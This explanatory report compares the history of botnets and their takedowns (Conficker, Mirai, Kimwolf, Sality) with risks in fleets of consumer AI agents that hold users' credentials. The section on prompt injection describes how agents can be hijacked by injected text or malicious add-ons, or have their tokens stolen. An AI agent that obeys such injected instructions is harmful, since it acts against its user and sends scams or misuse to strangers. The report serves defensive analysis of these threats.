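# Lessons from botnet history for fleets of AI agents holding user credentials

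## What a botnet is, and what an agent with a user's credentials is

A botnet is a set of internet-connected devices that one person or group, the operator, controls without the owners' consent. Each device, called a bot, runs software that lets the operator send it commands. Bots can be home computers, routers, cameras or phones. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, fake clicks on advertisements and mount denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood one target with traffic until it stops working. Many operators also rent out their botnets, so someone can order an attack without knowing how to build a botnet.

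An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with tools on a user's behalf. During 2026, several large companies began offering consumers agents that run continuously and hold credentials for their users' mail, calendars and shopping accounts. A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, key or token. A fleet is a group of many agents that share a product, a model or an owner.

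Like the devices that botnets were built from, the agents in a fleet are numerous, nearly identical, always online, and seldom watched by their owners. The fleet is not itself a botnet, since its users chose it and mostly get what they asked for. But an outsider who took over many agents could read, buy and write as their users, which a hijacked camera would not allow. Agents and botnet devices are alike in only some respects, which limits how much of the experience from fighting botnets applies to this danger.

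### The life of one bot

The Mirai botnet grew in 2016 by infecting devices such as home security cameras that still had their factory passwords. A program scanned the internet for these devices, logged in, and installed a small piece of malicious software. The cameras kept filming, so their owners noticed nothing. Personal computers were more often infected through an email attachment or a malicious web page.

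The new software then reports to the operator over a command channel, which carries instructions to the bots. In early botnets this was commonly a chat room on Internet Relay Chat, an old text-chat system, where the bots waited for someone to post an order. Later operators had their bots fetch orders from websites, or pass them from one bot to the next so that there was no central server to seize. The camera spends most of its time waiting for orders or looking for other devices to infect. When an order arrives, it joins thousands of other bots in flooding a stranger's website for ten minutes, using its owner's electricity and bandwidth.

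Someone outside the household usually discovers the infection. The target of the flood records the camera's address, or the owner's internet provider notices traffic to a known command server. Defenders can then attempt a takedown, which means cutting the operator off from the bots by seizing servers, redirecting traffic or making arrests. Redirected bots contact a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to count the bots and keep them from the operator.

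None of this removes the malicious software from the camera. The software lies dormant and keeps trying to call in, and an operator who regains the channel regains the camera. Clean-up, which means removing the software from the victim's own machine, is a separate job, and someone has to do it for an owner who does not know that anything is wrong. Some internet providers use quarantine, restricting an infected customer's connection until the customer deals with the infection. If the camera still has its factory password after clean-up, the next scan finds it again.

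Throughout an infection, the malicious software is separate from the camera's own software, and the command channel is usually separate from the camera's ordinary traffic. An analyst can therefore identify the malicious file and the command server. It isn't safe to assume either separation with AI agents.

### An agent rebooks a trip

Suppose an airline cancels a Thursday flight and emails the passenger, who has an always-on agent. Products differ in the details, so this example uses OpenAI's "dots", which are assistants inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects.

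The agent software, an ordinary program running on that computer, finds the airline's email in the mailbox. It sends the text to the AI model, along with the user's standing instructions and any notes it has kept. The model returns text containing a request to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for the hotel confirmation. The software runs the search and sends the result to the model, which returns the next request. Even a long errand consists of repetitions of this loop, and the model interacts with the outside world only through what the software does at its request.

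The airline offers no direct connection for agents, so the agent uses a web browser. Since December 2, 2026, a dot can sign in to websites there with the user's saved logins. The user approves the sign-in (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026), and a password kept in the password manager 1Password stays hidden from the model. After that one approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The model compares the remaining flights, the user agrees to one, and the agent books it. It then writes to the hotel in the user's name, moves two calendar entries and stores a note that the user dislikes early departures.

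Who can stop a misbehaving agent depends on where the agent and its model run. A dot's browser and model both run on OpenAI's computers. ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI product, runs either on the web with connected tools or on the user's desktop, where it can reach local files, apps and browsers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, usually runs on the user's own machine and calls a model that another company hosts. A company that hosts a whole fleet can halt it centrally. Nobody can do that for copies on private machines, although the model provider can refuse their calls.

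An agent's memory is also in the software. A language model by itself retains nothing from one task to the next, so the software stores text and feeds it back in. Dots draw on the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (Сизов, 2026). Users cannot delete memories one at a time, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). A user who suspects that one memory is bad therefore cannot remove it alone.

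Agents can also use add-ons, third-party packages that give them new abilities and that vendors tend to call skills or plugins. Сизов puts the number available to dots at more than 10,000, including Gmail, Slack and the grocery service Instacart. An add-on extends what an agent can reach, and it is written by an outsider the user has probably never heard of. Tran (2026) notes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that researchers found malware in hundreds of skills in OpenClaw's marketplace.

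By the end of the errand, this agent holds a token for the mailbox, another for the calendar, and a signed-in session with the airline.

### Access without the password

People used to give a program their password so that it could access another service for them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for granting access without sharing a password, describes several problems with this. The outside program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The user could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one of those programs exposed the password and everything it protected.

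Delegated access replaces the shared password with a permission. In the usual version, OAuth, the agent software sends the user to the mail company's login page. The user signs in there, so the password never reaches the agent, and consents to the access the software is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. The mail company gives the software a code as proof of consent, and the software exchanges the code for an access token. The token is a string that stands for a particular scope (what the holder may do) and lifetime. The software sends the token with each request, and the mail service checks it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists OAuth permissions among the safeguards on its connections to outside apps such as Google Drive and Outlook.

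Access tokens are generally short-lived, often lasting about an hour, so many services also issue a refresh token for software that runs longer, such as an agent working overnight. The software sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the mail service, and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. It can do this without prompting the user (Watson, 2026, *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*), though the refresh token does not renew the user's underlying permission. The user consents once, and the agent can keep acting until that permission expires or someone revokes it.

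Hardt illustrates the scheme with a printing service that gets access to a customer's protected photos. The scheme fits a trip-rebooking agent much less well, because the agent needs wide access to do its job. It has to be able to read all the user's mail, since nobody knows in advance which message will matter, and to send mail to anyone.

An agent that signs in through the browser with a saved login is even less restricted. The airline's site treats the session as an ordinary customer login, and in most cases no list of permitted actions keeps the agent out of the rest of the account. Hiding the password from the model guards against the serious loss of the password itself, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once signed in.

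A token shows that the user allowed the software to send mail. However its scope is set, it carries no information about why the software is sending a particular message, so the mail service receives the same valid token even if an outsider's text prompted the message.

### Prompt injection, and three cases that get confused

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it is reading as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives its user's instructions and that material as one continuous text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

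In *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treat it as a weakness in how agents are built that recurs across tasks and products. In the trip example, the dangerous text could be in the hotel's reply or on a page of travel advice. OpenAI lets users set rules for what a dot may do and runs a separate check before it acts. The Next Web reported in July that a similar review layer blocked every attempt to extract protected data in OpenAI's own adversarial tests of ChatGPT Work. That is a strong result on one kind of harm, but it doesn't show what happens when the injected text asks for, say, a misleading email. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI's position in December was that dots' protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

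A successful injection produces a hijacked agent, meaning a user's agent that carries out an outsider's instructions. A malicious add-on can do the same. The agent still runs where it always ran and uses its own tokens, so nothing looks new to the mail service. As Tran points out, the attacker may inherit whatever permissions the agent already had.

An outsider may instead steal a credential from an agent by copying a token and using it from another machine. Most tokens in use are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The agent may still be rebooking flights as told, and switching it off would not stop the outsider, so someone has to revoke the token.

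An attacker may run their own agent to write scam messages or operate fake accounts. The attacker set it up, gave it its goals and perhaps pays for the model it calls, so there is no wronged user to return control to. The obvious remedies are to ban the agent's accounts and, where a company hosts the model, to have that company refuse service.

One case can lead to another, as when a hijacked agent hands over its tokens and an attacker's agent then uses them. The cases are also hard to tell apart from outside. Tran writes that on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in early 2026, an account could belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script or a person posing as an agent, and the site gave few reliable cues to which it was. About 17,000 people were behind its roughly 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of about 88 each, so the number of accounts was a poor guide to the number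 of users, let alone victims.

### How many people have such agents

The best single figure for personal agents is the number of people using Meta's Muse. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and users can give it access to their inbox and wallet, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Hands its New AI Agent the Keys to Your Inbox*. Within weeks, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal company data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. This figure counts all users, some of whom will not have connected any account.

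新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported a larger number from OpenAI's developer day, more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex. That number includes people who only write code with these tools, so it is a poor measure of access to mailboxes. Still, the pool is growing quickly. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The company has more than 100 million paying users across its personal and business plans, according to 송.

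### The parts side by side

| Part of a botnet | Nearest part of a fleet | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hijacked agent | Partly. The agent may contain no malicious software, only text that misdirects it. |
| Malicious software | Malicious add-on, bad memory entry or injected text | Well for add-ons; doubtful for text. |
| Operator | Outsider whose instructions the agents carry out | Doubtful. An injection may steer one agent through one errand and give no lasting control. |
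| Command channel | Whatever the agents read: mail, web pages, posts | Doubtful. Legitimate material arrives by the same route, so defenders cannot simply seize it. |
| Flaw common to one make of device | Model, agent software or add-on that many agents share | Plausible, though text that misleads one agent may fail on the next. |
| Bandwidth and internet address | The user's accounts, tokens and name | Poorly. The attacker gains a different kind of thing. |
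| Takedown | Agent maker halts the agents, or model provider refuses their calls | Doubtful. Tokens that an attacker has already copied still work. |
| Clean-up | Removing add-ons and memory entries, replacing tokens | Partly. The work is spread over the agent and every service it could reach. |

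## How consumer devices were taken over

A botnet operator needs many devices with the same weakness and an easy way to find them. Conficker, in 2008, relied mainly on a missing Windows patch. Mirai, in 2016, relied on factory passwords, and Kimwolf, in 2025, on TV boxes that required no password. Each time, a fix or an obvious precaution already existed. Much of this history is therefore about why people and companies didn't use it.

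### Conficker and the missing patch

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. It searched the internet for Windows computers that lacked a security patch. Microsoft had released the patch on October 23, 2008, nearly a month before the worm appeared, according to Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran's *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points*. Computers that installed updates automatically were safe from the original version. A later version also spread through USB sticks and poorly protected shared folders.

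Even so, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch against Conficker in January 2009. Qualys' *Conficker Worm* (2009) put the share at about 30 percent. Qualys sells security scanning, and its estimate came from customers' scans of more than 9 million internet addresses, so it may not describe home computers well. The estimate covered machines open to infection, although the headline called them infected. Computerworld reported that in the spring, after heavy press coverage, Qualys's scans still found the patch missing from about one in five business computers.

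People were patching much faster than they used to. By Microsoft's count, 409 million systems installed the Conficker update in its first week, compared with 36 million when the Blaster worm struck in 2003. But there were so many Windows computers that the minority that were slow to update were still enough for an enormous botnet.

Some of that minority had a reason to wait. Porras and colleagues cite an outbreak in a Sheffield hospital as a sign that even careful organizations may turn off automatic updates for fear that a patch will break something. Infections were also densest where unlicensed copies of Windows were common and people rarely applied patches.

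Estimates of the Conficker botnet's size varied widely, partly because observers counted internet addresses. Many providers change their customers' addresses, so one computer can appear under several. By late January 2009, Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million addresses for the first version of Conficker and 6.7 million for the second. In early February, fewer than 1 million addresses were active at one time for the first version and fewer than 3 million for the second.

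### Mirai and the factory password

Mirai tried to log in to cameras, video recorders and routers with a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory defaults. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary users and recognized Mirai's scans by a quirk in the traffic.

Mirai emerged on August 1, 2016. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning for others, and within ten minutes 11,000 were infected. The total reached 64,500 after 20 hours and stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 during September. At the end of November a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, which briefly pushed the total to 600,000. By late February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. Over the whole period the researchers saw Mirai scans from 55.4 million addresses, which again shows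 that counting addresses can give a badly misleading picture of a botnet's size.

Mirai's password list covered products from dozens of companies, but a handful of manufacturers had an outsized effect on which devices it infected. The most common makers among the devices researchers could identify were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. This ranking is approximate, because only 31.5 percent of the responses they collected revealed the device's type, model or maker. A few companies can have this much influence because shipping every camera of one model with the same password puts the same weakness into every home that buys one.

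Most of the devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second by the researchers' estimate, thousands of times slower than an earlier worm that ran on servers. Yet in September 2016 the Mirai botnet hit security reporter Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, the largest attack recorded against the site up to then.

The operators also didn't need much skill. An earlier malware family had already guessed default passwords, and Mirai did the same with a longer list and a faster scanner. At the end of September 2016 someone published Mirai's source code, and competing operators were soon running their own versions. People still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026), published in August, describes one descendant.

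### Aisuru, Kimwolf and devices behind the router

Mirai could infect only devices it could reach from the open internet. Home routers normally block unsolicited incoming connections, which protected many badly made devices for years.

Aisuru, a botnet of devices such as routers and cameras, appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025 it was used to seed a variant named Kimwolf, according to a March report by the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Kimwolf reached devices behind home routers by misusing residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from a home.

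In January, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet included more than 2 million devices, citing the security company Synthient. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or login. These boxes cost $40 to $400, carry little-known brand names, and often promise free access to paid video services. Third-party merchants offered them on the websites of Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart. Some came with proxy software already installed, and others required the buyer to install it to get the free video.

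Synthient told the proxy companies about the weakness in December 2025 and published it on January 2. The largest of them blocked the route, and Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat. Other botnets then copied its approach and competed for the same devices. In March 2026, police and prosecutors in three countries acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026), the four had together infected more than three million devices by then, and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. That is nearly fifty times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs.

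### Why growth is fast at first and then stalls

A worm that picks its targets at random spreads much as a contagious disease does. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) gave the standard model in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, which they tested on Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The model has one equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1, and *t* is the time in hours. The left side, da/dt, is how fast that share grows. *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost none are infected.

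To derive the equation, suppose there are *N* vulnerable machines and a share *a* of them are infected. Each infected machine would infect *K* others per hour if every vulnerable machine it found were clean. Because a share *a* of those already have the worm, it infects only *K*(1 − *a*). The *Na* infected machines therefore cause *Na* × *K*(1 − *a*) new infections per hour, and dividing by *N* gives the equation.

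Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

*T* is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* and *T* from the number of scans that reached one organization, the Chemical Abstracts Service, each hour. Every infected server was equally likely to scan that site, so the number of scans rose in proportion to the number of infected servers. The best fit was *K* = 1.8 and *T* = 11.9. Each infected server therefore found about 1.8 others per hour at first, and half of the vulnerable machines were infected just before noon, US Central time, on July 19. With these values, the solution gives the following course for the day.

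| Central time, July 19, 2001 | Share of vulnerable servers infected |
|---|---|
| 7:54 a.m. | 0.07% |
| 8:54 a.m. | 0.45% |
| 9:54 a.m. | 2.7% |
| 10:54 a.m. | 14% |
| 11:54 a.m. | 50% |
| 12:54 p.m. | 86% |
| 1:54 p.m. | 97% |
| 2:54 p.m. | 99.5% |

Early in the morning nearly every vulnerable server is still uninfected, so (1 − a) is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The infected share doubles about every 23 minutes (ln 2 / *K*). Antonakakis and colleagues cite a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, from a separate study. Doubling slows as an outbreak proceeds, which may account for part of the difference. The number of new infections per minute peaks when half the vulnerable servers are infected. After that, most of the vulnerable servers the worm finds already have it. When 90 percent are infected, nine out of ten such finds are wasted, and the worm stalls for lack of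 new machines. The number of copies of the real worm also stopped rising, a few hours before the program shut itself off that evening.

The table also shows that defenders get little warning. The worm spreads from fewer than one in 200 vulnerable servers at 8:54 a.m. to half of them three hours later.

Code Red came back on August 1 because some servers with wrong clocks had kept it running. This time *K* was about 0.7, down from 1.8. The program hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that it was finding fewer targets. The drop suggests that administrators had fixed about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. Patching therefore left fewer servers to infect and lengthened the worm's doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour.

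The same reasoning explains how Kimwolf recovered after one attempt to cut off its control servers. Synthient's founder watched it grow from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days. Seizing servers reduces *a*, the share infected, but leaves *N* and *K* unchanged. Unless someone fixes the devices or closes the route to them, the botnet grows back.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that *K* is the same everywhere, that firewalls play no part, and that an infected machine stays infected. Mirai broke the last assumption, because restarting a device wiped the infection from its memory. A simple way to allow for this is to subtract a loss term, *ra*, where *r* is the share of infected devices that drop out each hour:

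da/dt = K a (1 − a) − r a

The infected share now levels off at 1 − *r*/*K* instead of 1. If *r* is a fifth of *K*, the outbreak settles at 80 percent of the vulnerable devices, with restarts and new infections in balance. If *r* is larger than *K*, the outbreak dies out. Mirai's long plateau in September 2016 looks more like such a balance than like a worm that had infected everything it could, though the total alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

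Mirai's early growth doesn't fit a constant *K* either. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that the botnet initially doubled every 75 minutes. At that rate, the 11,000 devices infected in the first ten minutes would have grown to 64,500 in a little over three hours, but reaching that number took most of a day. They suggest that growth was slowed by the devices' slow connections, unreliable password guessing or a bottleneck in the operator's own servers.

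The equation would need further changes to apply to agents. A hijacked agent that passes on a malicious message sends it to its user's contacts, not to random addresses, and *K* would depend on how often the contacts' agents obey the message.

### Why nobody fixed the devices

Owners seldom notice an infection because the device keeps working and most of these gadgets have no screen to show a warning. KrebsOnSecurity notes that examining home network traffic is beyond most internet users, and perhaps beyond many security experts. Owners are also hard to notify because, as Antonakakis and colleagues point out, nothing about such a device publicly shows who owns it, and makers have no established way to reach their customers.

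Manufacturers could have prevented most of this, but they earn money when they sell a device, and writing patches costs them money for years afterward. A shopper comparing two cameras can see the price and picture quality but not which company will still be fixing flaws in four years. A company that doesn't write patches can charge less. When its cameras are later used in an attack, someone else pays for the damage, which economists call an externality.

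In some recent cases the manufacturer appears to have been responsible. In late October 2026 Google acted against a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes, according to The Hacker News's *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Google is highly confident that Videostrong, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, deliberately built a backdoor into the boxes and sold access to criminals, who used them for advertising fraud and as residential proxies. Owners cannot remove the backdoor themselves. An earlier botnet, BadBox 2.0, involved more than 10 million Android devices with pre-installed malware, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Careful password use and patching would not have protected the people who bought these devices.

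The people most harmed by the attacks had usually never dealt with the devices' owners or makers. On the day of the attack on Krebs, 41.5 percent of the devices infected by Mirai were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Half of its targets were in the United States, excluding attacks on whole blocks of addresses. An American victim could hardly sue a household in Bogotá over its camera, and no American regulator had authority over the shop that sold it. Attacks could also harm companies that were not the intended target. In October 2016 Mirai disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter by flooding Dyn, a company that helped direct traffic to their sites. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers were probably after the PlayStation gaming network, which also used Dyn.

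Someone tends to act when a botnet harms the owners of infected devices or the networks they use. Conficker did little visible harm until April 2009, when some infected computers began offering their owners fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it, and police forces stepped up their search for the people responsible. Unlike Mirai, Aisuru drew most of its power from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon by October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Its outgoing attack traffic was so heavy that it risked collateral damage on those networks, which gave the providers a reason to care about infected customers.

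Later the same month, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies. This business is steadier than flooding targets with traffic, and it draws less attention because it causes no outages. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) describes another botnet in the same business, with an estimated 100,000 or more devices active each day.

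A hijacked agent can empty its user's account or embarrass the user in front of colleagues, so users have somewhat more reason than device owners did to notice a hijacking and to choose a careful agent maker. But if the agent sends a scam to a thousand strangers, the strangers suffer most of the harm, as Mirai's targets did.

### What device security laws require

Lawmakers responded by regulating the companies that make and sell the devices. California's SB 327, in force since January 2020, requires makers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, its maker can meet this standard by giving each unit its own password or making the user set a new one before first use. The law doesn't require updates. Only public officials such as the state attorney general can enforce it, so someone whose website was flooded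 cannot sue under it.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI Act) has applied to consumer devices since April 29, 2024. It bans passwords that are the same on every unit. Makers must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The act doesn't set the length of that period, but publishing it lets buyers, who can't see how secure a camera is, compare the support promised for different models. Importers and distributors also have duties, and fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

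The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers software as well as hardware, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Its reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

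From December 2027, digital products will have to meet security requirements to be sold in the EU, as Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must ship with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Makers must supply security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Where practical, the product must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. Unlike the two older laws, the Act shifts the cost of patching onto the company that sold the device.

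There is little direct evidence that any of these laws has reduced infections. Aisuru grew to record size on American networks more than five years after California's law took effect. That doesn't show that the law failed, since nobody knows how many of the infected devices predated it or how many more there would have been without it. The law may well have blocked part of Mirai's method while operators moved on to other weaknesses. A password rule would not have protected Kimwolf's TV boxes, which had no login, although the boxes would probably fail to meet any general standard of reasonable security. A company willing to sell criminals access to its customers' devices will probably not be deterred by a duty to publish a support period. Rules that bind importers and retailers have a better chance of keeping its boxes off the market.

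The case for automatic updates is better supported, though the evidence comes from outbreaks rather than studies of the laws. Windows computers that updated themselves escaped the original Conficker. When the router variant of Mirai struck Deutsche Telekom's customers in November 2016, the company could quickly send out a fix that required little effort from them, and the number of infected devices soon fell. That variant had got in through the remote-management system that makes such fixes possible, so that system needs protection too. A company that hosts a whole fleet of agents could send out a fix just as quickly, but when agents run on users' own machines, some users could be slow to update, like the minority who kept Conficker going.

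### Old devices stay in use

The most serious objection to all three laws is that they regulate the sale of devices, but botnets are built from devices people already own. The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will not apply to a camera sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it, although the duty to report exploited flaws covers older products.

Rules that apply only to new sales work slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every new camera is perfectly secure and owners replace an eighth of the old ones each year. After two years, three-quarters of the vulnerable cameras would still be running. For a worm that scans at random, *K* falls in proportion to the number of targets, so a worm as fast as Code Red would slow from *K* = 1.8 to 1.35. Its doubling time would rise from 23 minutes to about 31, a change that the people trying to stop it would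 hardly notice.

Current botnets still try flaws that are years old. FlyLegit, which had about 2,015 active bots in mainland China in early September 2026, spreads through weak passwords and known flaws, including a router flaw from 2018, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). Evooo1Bot, the Mirai descendant, has been trying a range of known flaws since July, the oldest from 2007, according to the security company Fortinet's account in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). These attempts don't prove that devices were infected, but operators would have little reason to keep trying a flaw that old if they never expected to find it.

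Updates cannot solve this once the maker stops writing them. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that the end of support can leave hundreds of thousands of working devices unprotected, much as happened with Windows XP, and that the danger grows until somebody takes them offline. An unsupported camera still films, so its owner has little reason to unplug it.

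## How botnets are commanded and how their command channels were cut

Defenders can't reach the owners of most infected devices, so they have usually targeted the command channel. Disabling it stops new orders but leaves the malicious software in place.

Every bot has to carry a way to find its orders, and a researcher who captures one bot can study it. Operators can't prevent this, so they have tried to make the knowledge hard to act on.

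### Seizing a central server

In the simplest design, the malicious software contains the address of one server, which every bot contacts. A researcher can run a captured copy on an isolated machine, see which address it contacts, and ask the hosting company or a court to shut the server down.

Most operators use a domain name, such as example.com, instead of the server's numeric address. If they lose the server, they can rent another and point the name at it. Defenders therefore try to take the name as well. The company that registered the name can point it at a sinkhole, a server the defenders control, and the bots then report there.

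*Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues) describes several early cases. When McColo, a hosting company that served many criminals, went offline in late 2008, spam fell by about two-thirds, but it returned to normal once the operators found new hosts. In 2009 defenders took over the domain names of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, but its operators bribed a registrar to return them. In late 2011 investigators physically seized the servers behind DNSChanger, which had been sending about 300,000 victims to the wrong websites. That seizure is widely considered a success.

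Nadji and colleagues also examined 45 botnets active in 2013 and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Most operators evidently valued the ease of running a central channel more than protection against seizure.

Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets, lost its control servers when McColo closed, but its operators could still regain control through other domain names. The security company FireEye registered those names first and kept the operators out for about two weeks. When FireEye could no longer afford to continue, the operators took the botnet back.

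### Conficker's daily list of domains

Conficker's operator made this kind of registration much harder. Each day the bots calculated a new list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried to contact them. The operator could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave orders there. The list changed the next day, so seizing an old name achieved nothing.

Researchers soon worked out the calculation, which let them register the names for future dates in advance. But they had to register every name, because the operator needed only one. The first two versions of Conficker had separate lists, which together produced 500 names a day. Support Intelligence, a security company, began registering them with its own money. Buying that many names commercially would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry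 Response* (2009).

The effort survived because ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, waived its fees, and the companies that run endings such as .com and .org agreed to block the names. On February 12, 2009, the participants announced themselves as a coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It had no official sponsor, and many of its members worked nights and weekends. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that by the day of the announcement the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

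The group pointed the domain names at sinkholes and pooled most of the data at Georgia Tech. The sinkholes let it count the bots but not send them instructions, because Conficker accepted only files that carried its operator's digital signature. For the same reason, a rival criminal could not take over the botnet by registering a name.

The group then made two small mistakes, failing to register one domain name for March 10 and another for March 17. Some bots used those names to update to a new version. Others had already updated on March 5, so the missed names explain only part of the update, which reached nearly a million computers in all.

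Those Conficker-infected computers could now choose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread over 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The new list would take effect on April 1, which left less than three weeks to organize a response. ICANN's staff had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national registries, the organizations that run those endings. Chinese authorities had quickly agreed to block the earlier names, and some analysts said they also took over names that already had owners without checking them first. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, reports that some registries would not act without a court order. When the list changes every day, even a one-day wait for an order can be too long.

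Blocking names also risked harming legitimate businesses, because the calculation sometimes produced names they already owned. One of Southwest Airlines' domains was due to come up on March 13, when traffic from millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the traffic to one of the group's sinkholes.

A short calculation shows why the longer list was such a problem. In the six weeks to March 17, the group had to block roughly 20,000 names and missed two, or about one in 10,000. If each name has that chance of slipping through, the chance of missing at least one on a given day is

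1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

where *n* is the number of names on the day's list. For 500 names this is about 5 percent. For 50,000 it is more than 99 percent, and the group would miss about five names on a typical day. It avoided this by automating much of the work and checking the names again before they came into use.

The longer list made things harder for the operator too. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a name that defenders failed to block would reach about 1 percent of the bots that day. But the new version could pass files directly between infected computers, so a small share might have been enough to start an update.

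On April 1 the group's enormous registration effort blocked the names, and nothing happened. About a week later the operator bypassed the block by using the direct connections between bots to deliver an update. It installed fake antivirus software and Waledac, another criminal's spam software.

Piscitello concluded that blocking names does not scale and called the containment temporary. The containment lasted longer for the two older versions, which still ran on millions of computers and had no comparable way around the blocked names. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes a group of more than 300 organizations that sent registries new lists of names each month and automatically checked that every name was blocked.

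Nearly everyone interviewed for the Rendon Group's study considered keeping the operator out a success, but they were members of the Conficker Working Group and so were judging their own work. The study also raises the possibility that the operator never tried very hard to regain control, perhaps because of the publicity. It isn't clear how much damage the working group prevented.

### Breaking a peer-to-peer network from within

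In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges orders with them. The operator can give an order to almost any bot, and the bots pass it along. Seizing one machine does little, because the others keep passing orders to each other without it.

Sality used this design for much of its life. It appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. The operator used it to install other malicious software. For the last eight years, that software was mainly a tool that swapped in the operator's cryptocurrency address when a victim copied one. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that the replacement addresses brought in at least $150,000.

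CrowdStrike, a security company, led the technical side of an operation against Sality on August 31, 2026. Sality's bots checked the signature on any software they received but didn't check who was joining the network, so defenders could join as ordinary members. They replaced the real machines on the bots' lists with sinkholes until the lists contained no machine that could deliver an order. The defenders could not directly contact most infected computers because they were behind firewalls, so those computers lost their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole.

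The operator could not easily fix the weakness, because a corrected version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet in two.

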